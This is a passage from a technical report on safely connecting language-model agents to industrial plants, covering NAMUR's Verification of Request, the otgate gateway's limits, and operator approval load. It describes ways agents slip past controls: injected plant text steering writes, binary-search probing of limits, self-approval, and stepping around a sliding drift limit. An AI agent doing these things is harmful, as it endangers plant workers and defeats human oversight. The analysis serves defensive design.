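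Most failures came from faults that the machines did not report. In one task, a conveyor section reported moving a plate that had stayed in place. The coordinator found another route in all ten runs, but the single agent succeeded in only four and the messaging specialists in five. In another task, every block at one assembly station was defective. The single agent switched to a second station in all ten runs. The coordinator switched in only two, and in the other eight it went back and forth between assembly and inspection until time ran out. Its two successful runs each took more than 250 tool calls, while an agent that knew of the fault would have needed only 18.

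A list of allowed skills doesn't prevent this kind of failure, because each step in the loop can be a permitted skill. On a real production line, hundreds of needless movements would waste material and wear out the machines. On the reactor, repeating a permitted heating step could be dangerous. A gateway therefore needs to limit both which skills an agent may call and how often it may call them.

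The agents also depended on the list of plate positions. Without it, the single agent's success rate across all nine tasks fell from 93% to 88%. A simulator always has the correct position of every plate, but a real factory would need sensors to confirm these positions, because a machine that wrongly reports success could otherwise put a false position on the list.

Xia (2026), in *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, tested language model agents on a real modular production line in a laboratory at the University of Stuttgart. A digital twin, a software representation kept synchronized with the equipment, provided the agents with a description of each machine and the addresses of its functions. A manager agent planned a sequence of skills, such as transporting a workpiece to the painting station. Operator agents broke each skill into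 smaller functions, such as docking the transport robot and loading it. People monitored the experiments throughout. The system planned and carried out 88% of 50 tasks that users described in ordinary language.

A second experiment tested single decisions in 100 cases. In each case, the model read a log of recent events and had to produce the command that matched a reference answer. GPT-4o got 81% right overall. It got 100% of the routine cases right but only 41% of the exceptions, such as missing parts and sensor failures, which made up about a third of the cases.

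One of the errors would have passed a check against a list of valid commands. A conveyor had failed to move forward, and the correct response was to alert a supervisor. The model instead ran the conveyor in reverse to clear a possible jam. The command was a real function with valid arguments, and the explanation was plausible enough for human raters to give it three points out of five. If the conveyor had stopped because someone's sleeve was caught in it, reversing it could have injured them.

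Further training on examples of events and correct commands raised GPT-4o's score to 100% on both routine cases and exceptions. The same kind of training lowered a Mistral model's score on exceptions from 19% to 9%. Xia cautions that such training changes a model's behaviour on all inputs and is suitable only when the inputs it will meet are well understood. This condition is hard to establish for emergencies, which are rare and varied. The models in both experiments are now old, and current ones may handle exceptions better, but these results do not show how much better.

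### Installing code after an engineer's confirmation

Kersting and Benndorf (2026), in *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion*, describe an assistant that writes PLC programs and has four levels of tool access:

1. The assistant answers questions in text and calls no tools.
2. It writes code on request and displays it in the chat.
3. The engineer starts a compilation, which translates the code for the PLC and reports errors.
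4. The engineer confirms deployment, and the new program goes to the PLC.

The assistant could read the plant's list of inputs and outputs, its labels, its hardware configuration and its existing programs. To write working code, it also needed the engineers to explain where the parts magazines stood, when each one counted as loaded and which way the conveyor ran. A list of tags does not describe the physical layout, so code can use every tag name correctly and still be wrong for the machine.

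Kersting and Benndorf demonstrated the assistant on one real machine, which sorts metal discs by colour. In the published exchange, the assistant correctly answered that the plant had no blue discs, then wrote a program for a sequence of red, chrome and black ones, which compiled. After a further question about the black discs and a second compilation, the engineer deployed the program and the machine ran it. The paper gives only this example and doesn't report the number of trials or a success rate.

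Successful compilation shows only that code follows the rules of the programming language. A program that opens the reactor's feed valve whenever the stirrer stops could still compile. Kersting and Benndorf note that judging whether code does the right thing requires testing it with the hardware or having an expert review it. They also cite Agents4PLC, an earlier code generator using GPT-4o, which produced verifiable code for 68% of easy tasks and 42% of medium ones.

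The engineer's confirmation is therefore the main protection against faulty logic, and its value depends on what the engineer has checked. In the published exchange, deployment directly follows compilation. *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* proposes a stronger sequence, in which agents generate a production program, run it in simulation and present it to an engineer for approval. The engineer would then see how the program behaves as well as what it contains.

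### Which errors each interface prevents

The table compares the three interfaces on the reactor, without any extra rules in the gateway.

| Possible error | Raw tag writes | Predefined skills | Code after confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tag | Possible for every tag the agent can write to | The skill fixes the tags, but the model can call the wrong skill or vessel | Possible unless a test or the engineer catches it |
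| Unsafe value | Accepted if the number format is valid | The skill can reject it, if engineers programmed a limit | Compiles if the data type is right |
| Steps in the wrong order | Possible at every step | Prevented within a skill, possible between skills | Possible, but tests can reveal it before installation |
| Right action at the wrong time | Possible | Possible unless the skill checks the plant's state | Possible if the program lacks the necessary condition |
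| Duration of a mistake | Until something overwrites the value | Until the skill ends, or longer if it leaves a setpoint behind | At every scan until someone changes the program |

Skills are the safest of these interfaces for an agent that acts while the plant is running, because engineers can put the order of steps and the necessary conditions into a tested program, where the model cannot change them. A skill called "write setpoint" that accepts any value, however, gives no more protection than a raw write. Gateway limits as tight as BCOOLER's can also make a raw write nearly as safe as a well-designed skill.

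Checking model-written code before installation lets engineers find the model's mistakes before they affect the plant. Once installed, the program runs without waiting for the model and issues the same commands given the same inputs and stored state. However, the model cannot help with a fault that the program doesn't cover.

The interface also affects how much damage misleading information can do. In a 2025 demonstration, text read from a plant system could steer an agent into unintended writes. A misled agent that uses raw writes can change any tag it has access to, while one that uses skills can only misuse the skills on its list. With confirmed code, an engineer has a chance to notice the change before it takes effect.

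Many agents don't need write access, but unless a gateway starts in read-only mode, an engineer who forgets to configure it will give the agent that access by mistake. *IndustriConnect* describes adapters with a setting on each server that enables or disables writing, but doesn't give the default. Buyers of commercial MCP gateways should look up the default in the documentation, confirm it on a mock before connecting the plant, and make sure that the agent can't change the setting itself.

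## NAMUR's Verification of Request: checking requests from outside the control system

A program that can only read a plant's data can still influence the plant if it can request changes and other software decides whether to make them. NAMUR, the process industry's association of automation users, describes such an arrangement in its recommendation NE 178, Verification of Request (VoR). The requester asks for a change but never writes to a controller itself. Software on the plant's side checks who is asking, finds the variables the change would affect and checks the state of the plant before writing anything.

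NAMUR describes its recommendations as accounts of current engineering practice rather than pure standards, so NE 178 guides plant owners and suppliers but does not bind them. NAMUR recommendations are often a basis for talks with manufacturers.

### Why data first flowed only outward

NE 178 is part of the NAMUR Open Architecture (NOA), which NAMUR first presented in November 2016. By then many sensors and valves could report on their own condition, such as when they needed calibration, but getting this information out through an existing control system took enormous effort. *MTP and NOA* (2021), a joint report by the German industry bodies NAMUR, ProcessNet, VDMA and ZVEI, describes the remedy as a second data channel that runs beside the control system and leaves that system unchanged.

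NOA divides a company's systems into three domains. Core process control is the existing automation, from field devices and PLCs to the operators' screens. Plant-specific monitoring and optimisation contains programs that serve one plant, such as an agent that shortens batch times on the example reactor. Central monitoring and optimisation contains programs that serve several plants, such as a cloud service that compares reactors at different sites.

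At first, data could flow only outward from core control to the other two domains. NAMUR's *NE 175 is newly published* (2020) introduces the overall concept and states that the second channel will not affect the automation system. NE 177 followed in April 2021 with requirements for the gateway on that channel. NAMUR's *NE 177 is newly published* (2021) explains that the gateway is needed because the interface must not compromise the security goals of core automation. According to Process Worldwide's *New Namur Recommendation*, NE 177 specifies one-way data flow without feedback. It also defines two levels of protection, NOA Basic and NOA Extended, using the industrial security standard IEC 62443-3-3.

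According to the joint report, monitoring and optimisation programs face lower requirements than core control, for example on availability. If nothing can flow back from these programs to the control system, a fault or break-in at one of them cannot move a valve. Zhao, Schoon and colleagues (2026) warn in *An Edge-Native Industrial Verification of Request System* that strictly enforcing this one-way flow is difficult if engineers build the gateway from OPC UA's publish-and-subscribe messages.

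One-way flow also requires a person to carry any useful results back into the plant, as Google's operators did with the AI's cooling recommendations. NE 178 adds a controlled route for such results. NAMUR's *WG 2.8 Automation Architectures* dates NE 178 to 10 March 2025. According to the summary published by Valve World Expo, it aims to return recommendations for action to core control in a highly automated way without endangering the plant's availability or safety.

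### The steps of a request

Pakala and Diedrich, in *Modelling of NOA 178 Verification of Request concept*, built a small working model from a published account of the draft. The model consists of three programs. The request issuer belongs to one of the two optimisation domains and communicates only with the VoR server. The VoR server passes requests to the VAS (virtual automation server), the only one of the three that writes to the plant.

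| Step | Question it answers | Who performs it |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication and authorisation | Who is asking, and may they ask for this? | VoR server |
| Verification | Does the request satisfy the owner's basic rules? | VoR server |
| Mapping | Which plant variables would change? | VoR server or VAS server |
| Acceptance | Is the plant ready for a change now? | VAS server |
| Mapping verification | Are these particular changes necessary and permissible? | VAS server |
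| Execution | None: the server writes the new values | VAS server |
| Feedback | What happened to the request? | VAS server to VoR server, then VoR server to issuer |

The issuer identifies itself with a password or certificate, and the VoR server rechecks the issuer's rights at every request. Verification then applies true-or-false rules that the plant owner writes. Zhao and colleagues, who built their own prototype, give a sample set of rules that reject a request if it lacks a description, a parameter, a new value or a positive priority number, but a dangerous request that has all four would pass.

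Mapping turns the request into changes to specific variables. The prototype by Zhao and colleagues compares the request's stated purpose with a list of permitted types of change. For example, "motor speed configuration" maps to the motor's speed setpoint, with an upper limit of 2,000 revolutions per minute (rpm). If the purpose isn't on the list, the system rejects the request. This restricts an agent much as predefined skills do, since the agent can request only the types of change that an engineer has prepared.

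Working from the published recommendation, Zhao and colleagues list a further step, propagation, between mapping and acceptance. Mapped requests wait in a priority queue, which the prototype stores on disk so that a power cut doesn't erase them. Acceptance comes after the queue, so it uses the plant's state when the request leaves the queue, not when it arrived. By then, the reason for the request may no longer apply, and the paper describes no expiry time for queued requests.

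The sample acceptance rules require key personnel to be present and the equipment to be available, idle and free of warnings. During mapping verification, the prototype calculates the exact value it would write. If the request is for a 30% increase, the prototype reads the current value, adds 30% and compares the result with the limit.

The issuer doesn't need to know the plant's internal addresses. It describes the change by its function, such as closing the valve that lets water into the tank, and a table on the servers links this description to a variable. According to Valve World Expo's summary, one purpose is to protect know-how about the plant's internal architecture. The table also improves security, because a hijacked issuer can't request a change to a variable that the owner left out of it. Engineers can also rename a tag without modifying the issuer's program.

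Keeping the addresses secret is harder. In Pakala and Diedrich's model, outside applications have read-only access to the OPC UA server that represents the valves, so they could probably find the addresses there. In the other prototype, the feedback on a successful request includes the name of the setpoint that was changed, although NE 178 calls for feedback that reveals no internal information. The plant's main protection is that the issuer has no write access, which remains true even if the addresses leak.

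### A request to stop the water supply

Pakala and Diedrich demonstrate the steps on a water tank with an inlet valve, an outlet valve and a level sensor. The tank's own controller closes the inlet and opens the outlet when the level reaches one unit below the maximum, and does the reverse at one unit above the minimum. For example, if the minimum is 20 and the maximum is 100, it switches at 21 and 99.

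Suppose an outside program asks the plant to close the inlet because the water source is about to shut down for good. The owner wants a reserve in the tank, so the rule requires the level to be above the average of the two thresholds, (20 + 100) / 2 = 60.

If the level is 75, the request goes through as follows:

1. The issuer sends an identifier, a description of the change, its expected impact, a priority and the time.
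2. The VoR server checks the issuer's credentials and whether it may make this request. The model allows only two types, closing the inlet and opening it.
3. The VoR server translates the description into "close valve 0041", and the VAS server finds the address of that valve's switch.
4. The VAS server accepts the request at once, because this tank needs no staff nearby during the change.
5. The VAS server reads the level from the plant and finds that 75 is above 60.
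6. The VAS server closes the inlet and then the outlet, so that the tank keeps its water. It reports success to the VoR server, which informs the issuer.

At a level of 50, the first four steps have the same result but the fifth fails, so both valves stay as they were and the issuer receives a rejection. The two requests are identical, and their outcomes differ only because of a measurement taken just before the write.

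Pakala and Diedrich require the level to be above the average, but their VAS server rejects a request only if the level is below it. At exactly 60, a request fails the requirement, but the server does not reject it. The difference hardly matters for a tank, but a plant owner has to decide such cases before a programmer does so by accident.

The model also assumes that the valves always match their variables. Its success message confirms only that the variables were written, not that the water has stopped. The tank's controller keeps its original program, which would reopen the inlet valve if someone later opened the outlet to use the reserve and the level fell to 21. An owner who approves a type of request therefore needs to consider how the existing controller will react afterwards.

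### Requests with several changes

The water-tank request changes two valves, and carrying out half of it could be worse than refusing it. The reserve can drain if only the inlet closes, and if only the outlet closes, the tank keeps filling until its controller intervenes. Under NE 178, the system rejects the whole request unless every change in it is possible.

Zhao and colleagues give an example in which two pumps feed materials A and B in a ratio of 1 to 3. Their sample limits keep pump A below 20 kilowatts and pump B below 30. Suppose each material's flow is proportional to its pump's power, and the pumps are running at 8 and 24 kilowatts. A request for 25% more of both materials would need 10 and 30 kilowatts. Pump A would stay within its limit but pump B wouldn't, so the system changes neither. Raising pump A alone would have made the ratio 1 to 2.4 and could have spoiled the batch.

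A check made before the writes can't guarantee that they will all succeed. The OPC UA rules allow a server to carry out one write and fail at the next, and neither prototype's description includes a way to undo the first. One remedy is to program a PLC function that receives both values together and applies them in the same scan.

### How far the checks can be trusted

VoR sets the order of the checks, but the plant owner has to write them. The water-tank rule is more useful than the 2,000 rpm limit because it depends on the current level, while a fixed range doesn't account for the state of the plant. On the reactor, a useful temperature rule would depend on the amount of unreacted feed. If the plant has no sensor for that, the owner needs a model to estimate it, and the reliability of the check is then limited by the accuracy of the estimate.

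Errors in the mapping table can also go undetected in the later steps. If the table links a request for reactor 2 to the setpoint of reactor 3, the system may check the limits correctly and still heat the wrong vessel. Zhao and colleagues criticise Pakala and Diedrich's model for a related weakness. The model assumes that the VoR server has complete information about the plant's structure, without specifying how to obtain that information or keep it confidential.

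Zhao and colleagues tested their own system on an industrial computer connected to a modular laboratory plant. One valid request set a stirrer motor to 700 rpm, and the system carried it out. Seven other cases each tested a different reason for refusal, including an unknown user, an operator without the right to change motor speed, a missing description and a value outside the limits. The system responded correctly in all eight cases. This confirms that every step can stop a request, but one valid case gives little evidence of how often valid requests would fail. The tests also did not include a harmful request that satisfied all the rules.

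The sample acceptance rules suit changes between production runs. Under these rules, VoR would refuse a request for extra cooling during a run because the equipment isn't idle, and an active warning would be a second reason to refuse it. An owner could write separate rules for requests that make the plant safer. Otherwise, the emergency response has to come from the plant's own controllers and safety instrumented system (SIS), which act without a VoR check.

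### Using VoR for language-model agents

The design is older than language-model agents. A German conference paper, *NOA Verification of Request* (2018), covered returning results from cloud services to a plant. The expected requesters were optimisation programs, which request a small range of changes. Most of the protection also works for agents because it doesn't depend on how the requester reaches its decisions, but agents make some details more important.

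The checking system has to interpret the description of the requested change. The water-tank model permits only two requests, so a simple lookup can do this. If a plant used a language model to interpret free text instead, an attacker could try prompt injection against the checking system as well as the agent. Matching the request against a fixed list avoids this.

Repeated requests are another weakness, because an agent that retries after each refusal can find a limit quickly. If it knows only that the motor's limit lies between 0 and 4,000 rpm, it can halve the range after each answer and find the limit to within 1 rpm in 12 requests. Every accepted attempt also changes the motor's speed. Relative changes are risky too, because an accidental repeat compounds them. If a request for 30% more is sent twice at 700 rpm, the setpoint rises to 1,183 rpm, which is still within the limit. Neither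 paper describes a cap on the number of requests, so an owner would have to add one, and preferably also allow only absolute values.

Zhao and colleagues also let an optimisation program installed on the same device skip authentication and authorisation, because only the system's manager can install it. That may be acceptable for a program with fixed behaviour, but an agent in its place could read misleading text and then request any change in the mapping table, including changes that should be outside its role.

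A separate NAMUR recommendation, NE 194 from November 2024, covers outside software that writes control values continuously. It defines an interface for advanced process control, with a procedure for switching the outside program on and off. According to NAMUR, the interface also checks the values exchanged against configurable limits.

### Automatic acceptance and human approval

Pakala and Diedrich report that NE 178 asks for efforts to automate acceptance without human intervention. Zhao and colleagues also present full automation as a benefit, because it relieves operators of work, speeds up changes and makes human error less likely. Full automation is reasonable for frequent, minor adjustments, because an operator who had to confirm every request might soon stop reading them.

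VoR fits less well with Xavier and colleagues' advice to require human approval for safety-critical writes, or with official calls for human involvement. The sample rule that key personnel must be present doesn't amount to approval, because it reads one true-or-false variable and the person on site may know nothing about the request. Early demonstrators left more to people. Yokogawa's *Verification of Request*, a company blog post from August 2019, describes three, shown in 2017 and 2018, that sent advice through a VoR check to the operators' screens.

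An owner can combine the two approaches by making approval an acceptance condition for selected types of request. A change to an idle stirrer could pass automatically, while a request to heat the reactor would wait for an operator. Because mapping verification comes after acceptance, the system can check the temperature and the feed again before it writes, even if the operator takes ten minutes to decide.

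### Industrial use so far

In 2019 Yokogawa wrote that no complete commercial application returned results to the control system through VoR. The 2021 joint report describes a larger project at Bayer, which was using NOA to collect condition data from more than 4,000 measuring points, but that data flowed only outward.

Products for the return route have since appeared. Zhao and colleagues mention proprietary solutions from ABB and Emerson, two suppliers of control systems, but state that industry has not yet fully implemented NE 178's mechanism. Their own system has run only in the laboratory, where operators triggered requests by hand because the connection to the cloud was unfinished.

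Work on common specifications continues. Weber reported in *NOA Cooperation Kicks Off* (March 2025) that NAMUR, ZVEI (a manufacturers' association) and PROFIBUS & PROFINET International (PI, an industrial communications organisation) were planning a pilot plant and, later, certification tests for NOA products. PI's *Call for Experts* (2025) invited members to register for a new VoR working group by 16 January 2026. As of late 2026, no measured results from a production plant appear to be public.

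## otgate: limits on every value an agent writes

Under NE 178, the plant owner writes the rules for each request, including any cap on how often an agent may make requests or how far it may move a value in total. otgate, a small open-source gateway between MCP and OPC UA, has settings for both caps. An agent reads and writes tags through it as it would through any other MCP server. otgate holds the only intended connection to the OPC UA server and checks every call against a policy file before passing it on.

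The software is at version 0.1 and has no safety certification. Glama's *otgate* page, part of a directory of MCP servers, reproduces the developer's documentation and lists the program's quality as "not tested". The developer reports automated tests against simulated equipment but no use in a plant. The documentation also contradicts itself in places. Its list of limitations states that every caller is treated the same, but the setup instructions describe a separate policy for each agent. The rules are still a useful example because they are few and simple enough to work through by hand.

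### The rules for one reactor

The example policy covers two tags on a reactor. The agent may read the measured temperature, and it may write the temperature setpoint if a person approves. otgate denies access to any tag the policy does not list, so forgetting to list a tag limits what the agent can do rather than giving it unintended access.

The first numerical limit is the value range. A new setpoint *v*, in °C, must satisfy

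40 ≤ *v* ≤ 80.

A request for 85 °C fails this test in any plant state.

The second limit is the rate of change, 5 °C per 60 seconds. The documentation gives it in words, and the natural reading is

|*v* − *v*<sub>last</sub>| ≤ 5 × Δ*t* / 60,

where *v*<sub>last</sub> is the last value otgate let through and Δ*t* is the number of seconds since then. In the developer's demonstration, the setpoint is 50 °C and the agent asks for 78 °C one second later. The change is 28 °C and the allowance is less than 0.1 °C, so otgate refuses. On this reading the allowance grows while the agent waits. After eight minutes without a write, a single jump from 40 to 80 °C would satisfy the rate rule.

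Cumulative drift is the third limit, and it would stop that jump. otgate compares the new value with the setpoint of an hour ago:

−10 ≤ *v* − *v*(*t* − 3,600 s) ≤ 10.

A call limit restricts the number of calls, *n*, within a chosen interval:

*n* ≤ *N*.

The reactor policy sets no call limit, though an owner might add one, such as 12 calls an hour. Without one, an agent could switch the setpoint between 50 and 55 °C once a minute and never exceed the rate or drift limit. It would make 480 changes in an eight-hour shift and wear out the steam valve. In *Securing Agent Access to the UNS Guardrails for Autonomous Actions*, Manditereza proposes limits of two writes a minute for an oven or furnace and perhaps 20 changes per shift for heating and ventilation. He works for HiveMQ, which sells MQTT brokers, and offers these numbers as illustrations without test results.

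The policy also contains an interlock that makes otgate read the reactor's emergency shutdown tag before each write and refuse the write if the shutdown is active. According to the documentation, otgate checks whether the policy lists the tag being written, then checks the access level, value range, interlocks, rate of change and approval, and stops at the first failure. The documented order omits the drift and call limits.

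*Narrow and Deep* describes similar limits already running on an air-handling system, a test plant that a research institute built from commercial equipment. The plant's write path limits the size of each step, the change per hour and the cumulative change. It also enforces a waiting time between changes so that a slow process can respond before the agent acts again. otgate's documentation doesn't describe a waiting time or a check for recent changes by a person.

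### How far small steps can go

A rate limit checks each write separately, so an agent can still make a large change in small steps. At 5 °C a minute, it could raise a setpoint from 50 to 80 °C in six minutes. The drift limit prevents this. In the documentation's example, an agent raises the setpoint from 50 °C in steps of 2.5 °C. otgate allows 52.5, 55, 57.5 and 60 °C, but refuses 62.5 °C, which would be 12.5 °C above the starting point.

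But the drift limit applies to a sliding hour, so the agent can continue once the earlier moves are more than an hour old. In the table's example, the setpoint starts at 50 °C, where it has been for more than an hour, and the operator approves every write.

| Time | New setpoint | Setpoint one hour earlier | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | 55 °C | 50 °C | +5 °C |
| 0:02 | 60 °C | 50 °C | +10 °C |
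| 1:01 | 65 °C | 55 °C | +10 °C |
| 1:03 | 70 °C | 60 °C | +10 °C |
| 2:02 | 75 °C | 65 °C | +10 °C |
| 2:04 | 80 °C | 70 °C | +10 °C |

All six writes satisfy the policy, and the setpoint reaches the top of the range in about two hours. A total move of *D* under a drift limit of *d* per interval *W* takes roughly (*D*/*d* − 1) × *W* when *D* is a multiple of *d*. Moving across the full range, from 40 to 80 °C, takes about three hours.

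The drift limit gives people two hours to notice a trend, but it still allows every value between 40 and 80 °C. Each of those values must therefore be safe by itself, for as long as the agent might hold it and in every plant state where the policy allows writes. Whether 80 °C is safe depends on how much unreacted feed the vessel holds. The low end can also be unsafe, because at 40 °C the reaction may be so slow that incoming feed accumulates, then releases its heat all at once when the vessel warms up.

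An interlock can make the range depend on the plant's state. For example, the PLC could calculate a true-or-false tag for "too much unreacted feed", and the policy could refuse setpoint writes while it is true.

That interlock would also refuse a lower setpoint, since otgate can so far only deny the whole write. The drift limit restricts cooling too. If the setpoint has been at 80 °C for an hour and the reaction starts to speed up, the agent cannot set it below 70 °C for the next hour. The drift rule has separate lower and upper bounds, so an owner could permit a fall of 40 °C and a rise of 10 °C. The rate rule would still limit the fall to 5 °C a minute.

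### Lost connections, records and trial runs

otgate fails closed in most situations. If it cannot reach the OPC UA server, it returns an error and records that the write did not happen. If it cannot read an interlock's tag, it denies the write. It also refuses to start if a policy file is missing or if an agent and the operator have the same access token. If otgate itself crashes, the agent loses its connection while the PLC keeps running the process at the last setpoint.

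By default, otgate keeps the history for its rate check in memory. A restart erases this history, so the first write to a rate-limited tag afterwards gets no rate check. An owner can prevent this by saving the history to a file. The documentation does not specify whether a restart also erases the drift history. If a restart does erase it, a request to go from 50 to 78 °C just afterwards would have to pass only the range check, the interlock and the operator.

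Each call adds one line to an audit log, with the time, the tag, the value, the decision, the reason and whether otgate carried out the write. Each line also records the agent that requested the write, even if an operator approved it. The lines survive a program crash, but a power cut could erase the latest ones because otgate does not force each line to disk.

In shadow mode, otgate applies its rules but logs the writes it would have allowed as "WOULD execute" instead of carrying them out. An owner can run an agent this way for weeks beside a working plant. The plant does not respond to the agent, unlike in ENEOS's advisory phase, when operators entered the recommendations they accepted. An agent that asks for 55 °C and sees no change may ask for 60 °C, which it would not have done if the first write had worked. The log is therefore a good record of an agent's first move in a given situation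 but a poorer record of what it would do next.

### Approval by a person

When an agent asks to change the reactor's setpoint, otgate stores the request and gives the agent a reference number. An operator can list the waiting requests and approve or deny each one. A request that nobody answers expires after a set time without affecting the plant.

The agent must not be able to approve its own requests. otgate can run two separate network channels, each with its own access token. The agent's channel only lets it read, write and browse tags, while the operator's channel has the approval tools and the audit log. In the simplest setup, which the developer intends for local use, one process offers all the tools, so a connected agent could call the approval tool itself.

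Manditereza describes a similar separation for MQTT. The agent may publish only to a topic for proposed setpoints, and an approval service with its own identity copies accepted values to the live topic.

After an operator approves a request, otgate checks it again against the policy and the current state of the process before writing the value. If the emergency shutdown has become active while the request waited, otgate records the approval and blocks the write. The second check catches only the changes that the policy covers. Suppose the agent requests 75 °C while the vessel holds only solvent, and the operator approves it twenty minutes later, after feeding has begun. Unless the policy has an interlock for the feed, the request passes both checks.

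The operator also needs enough information to judge the request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about AI agents that work on computer files. It attributes 31 of them partly to approval prompts that showed a command without its effect, and 80 to users who had switched on automatic approval. On the reactor, a prompt should at least include the measured temperature, the stage of the batch, the amount of unreacted feed, the changes of the last few hours and the agent's reason.

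### How many requests an operator can handle

An agent that works on BCOOLER's five-minute cycle and needs approval for each change would request it 12 times an hour. The best-developed comparison is guidance on alarms, mainly EEMUA 191, a guideline from an association of equipment users, and ISA-18.2, an American standard. EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024) is the fourth edition of the guideline. Dunn and Sands (2020), in *Alarm management questions that everyone asks*, describe the international standard IEC 62682 as almost identical to ISA-18.2.

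Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021) reproduces the ISA-18.2 targets for the long-run average alarm rate at one operator's position. The table adds daily totals and figures for the agent.

| Load on one operator | Per 10 minutes | Per hour | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms, "very likely to be acceptable" | 1 | 6 | 144 |
| Alarms, "maximum manageable" | 2 | 12 | 288 |
| Approval requests every five minutes | 2 | 12 | 288 |

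The agent's requests alone would match the maximum manageable alarm rate. If the plant also produced an acceptable six alarms an hour, the total would be 18 interruptions an hour.

The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) explains that the target of one alarm per ten minutes is based on about how long an operator needs, on average, to assess the situation, take action and see the process recover. According to the trade magazine *Chemical Engineering*, the figures come largely from the practical experience of the companies on the committees. They are not precise measurements of human limits.

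ISA-18.2 defines an alarm as signaling a malfunction or abnormal condition that requires a timely response, whereas an operator can let an approval request for more heat expire. But answering the request carefully takes similar work. Hollifield's *Understand and Cure High Alarm Rates* contrasts a stopped pump, which an operator simply restarts, with a high level in a tank that has three inlets and three outlets. Any flow or combination of flows could be the cause, and an operator might manage only a few such alarms in an hour. Deciding whether a reactor can safely go to 65 °C is more like diagnosing the tank than restarting the pump.

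Many control room operators had little attention to spare even without agents. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (2005) surveyed 37 operator consoles in refining and petrochemicals. About a third averaged less than one alarm per ten minutes, and another quarter averaged one to two. The remaining two in five or so averaged more than two, which is above the maximum manageable rate. The survey is old, and plants have worked on their alarm systems since, but an owner should measure the existing load before adding requests to it.

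HPOG's *Alarm handling*, a briefing note for the oil and gas industry, describes the explosions at an Australian gas plant in September 1998 that killed two people and injured eight. Investigators found that operators routinely ignored the 300 to 400 alarms they received each day. The agent's 288 requests would come close to that number.

The most direct evidence on approval prompts comes from programmers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026, reports that users of the coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands were probably safe, so the rate alone does not prove carelessness. In a test with planted dangerous commands, people blocked 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%, according to the software site Hyrax. The share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 89%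 of the same commands.

Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most prompts with its classifier, so it had an interest in the outcome. Plant operators also have different training from programmers and more to lose from a bad approval. Still, an agent that asks for approval every five minutes would reach 50 prompts in just over four hours, well within a shift.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending more actions to a person can reduce safety, because each prompt uses up attention that a later one may need. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Microsoft's proposal to refer only high-impact or uncertain actions to a reviewer. otgate's documented policy makes this difficult because it sets approval for a whole tag, so a change of half a degree needs the same approval as one of ten degrees. An owner could instead have the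 agent submit one proposal for each stage of a batch, or use an interlock to block the agent's requests while the operator is dealing with many alarms.

Owners can also test whether approval works. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long reviewers take and how often they reject or edit a proposal. It also recommends planting clearly wrong proposals and blocking their execution. On the reactor, a supervisor could submit a request for 78 °C during feeding and see whether the operator catches it. If operators approve most of these planted proposals, the agent is in practice running without human review.

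### What limits on single tags miss

Each of otgate's numerical limits applies to one tag, but a hazard can come from the values of several tags combined. Suppose the agent may set the feed anywhere up to 8 kg a minute and the cooling valve anywhere from half to fully open. At full feed the reaction releases 150 kW. The jacket removes 160 kW with the valve fully open and 100 kW with it half open. Full feed is safe with full cooling, and half cooling is safe at a lower feed rate, but full feed with half cooling leaves a surplus of 50 kW, even though both values are within their limits. In a vessel holding 2 tonnes of solvent with a specific heat of 2 kJ/(kg·°C), the temperature would rise by about 0.75 °C a minute, and faster as the reaction sped up.

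An interlock could block increases in feed while the cooling valve is less than fully open. But the agent could then raise the feed first and close the valve afterwards, so the valve's tag needs a matching interlock. Together, the two interlocks would also block safe combinations of moderate feed and moderate cooling. otgate has no documented rule that calculates a limit from several tags, and it cannot write two values as one unit. Judging combinations properly requires a check that predicts how the process will respond.

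Failing closed protects against missing readings but not against false ones, which look valid. In the reactor policy, the range, rate and drift rules check only the setpoint, not the measured temperature. If the thermometer reads 10 °C too low, a controller set to 80 °C will heat the liquid to 90 °C, even though every write passed the checks. An interlock is just as vulnerable if its tag is stuck at "false".

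The rules can also be wrong. If an engineer types 360 seconds for the drift interval instead of 3,600, the agent can go from 50 to 80 °C in less than 15 minutes. A forgotten interlock produces no error message. otgate's automated tests confirm that the program enforces the policy as written, but only someone who knows the reactor can tell whether 80 °C is the right limit. Based on their attacks on laboratory controllers, Zhou and colleagues suggest a candidate defence that rejects writes that conflict with the operating mode or the current process state, and guards hazardous regions instead of only extreme values.

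The developer describes otgate as a complement to hardware interlocks and the SIS, not a replacement for them. An owner should give it no credit in a safety calculation. Its limits have no effect on an agent that can reach the OPC UA server by another network route.

### Why otgate does not belong in a fast loop

The developer reports that otgate adds an average of 0.16 milliseconds to a call, making it take about 20% longer than a direct read. The measurement used a simulated reactor on a local connection. A write takes longer because otgate first reads the server again for its rate and interlock checks. These delays are negligible for a language model that needs seconds to choose a setpoint.

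A fast control loop needs an answer within a fixed time on every scan, and otgate's average response time doesn't guarantee that, even though it fits easily into a PLC's 20-millisecond scan. When otgate loses its connection, it waits and retries before reporting an error, which could take many scans. It also runs as a single copy, so a crash would cut the loop until otgate was restarted. A pressure controller may also need to close a valve at once, and a rate limit designed for a slow reactor would refuse the command. The developer recommends using otgate for setpoints that change over seconds or longer and leaving fast loops to the PLC or DCS.

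## The Simplex architecture: a simple controller that takes over

When a gateway such as otgate rejects a bad setpoint, the old one stays in force, even if the plant now needs a different one. The Simplex architecture adds a second controller for this situation. A capable program that nobody can fully verify runs the plant most of the time. A simple, verified controller stands by, and decision logic switches control to it before the plant reaches a state it cannot recover from. Google's fallback to ordinary control works on the same principle.

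### Why the backup should be simple

In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, the computer scientist Lui Sha (2001) questioned the common belief that software becomes more robust when several different versions do the same job. A lecture based on his slides, the University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, expresses the argument as a formula:

*R* = *e*<sup>−*kCt*/*E*</sup>,

where *R* is the probability that a program runs for time *t* without failing, *C* is its complexity, *E* is the effort spent on it and *k* is a constant.

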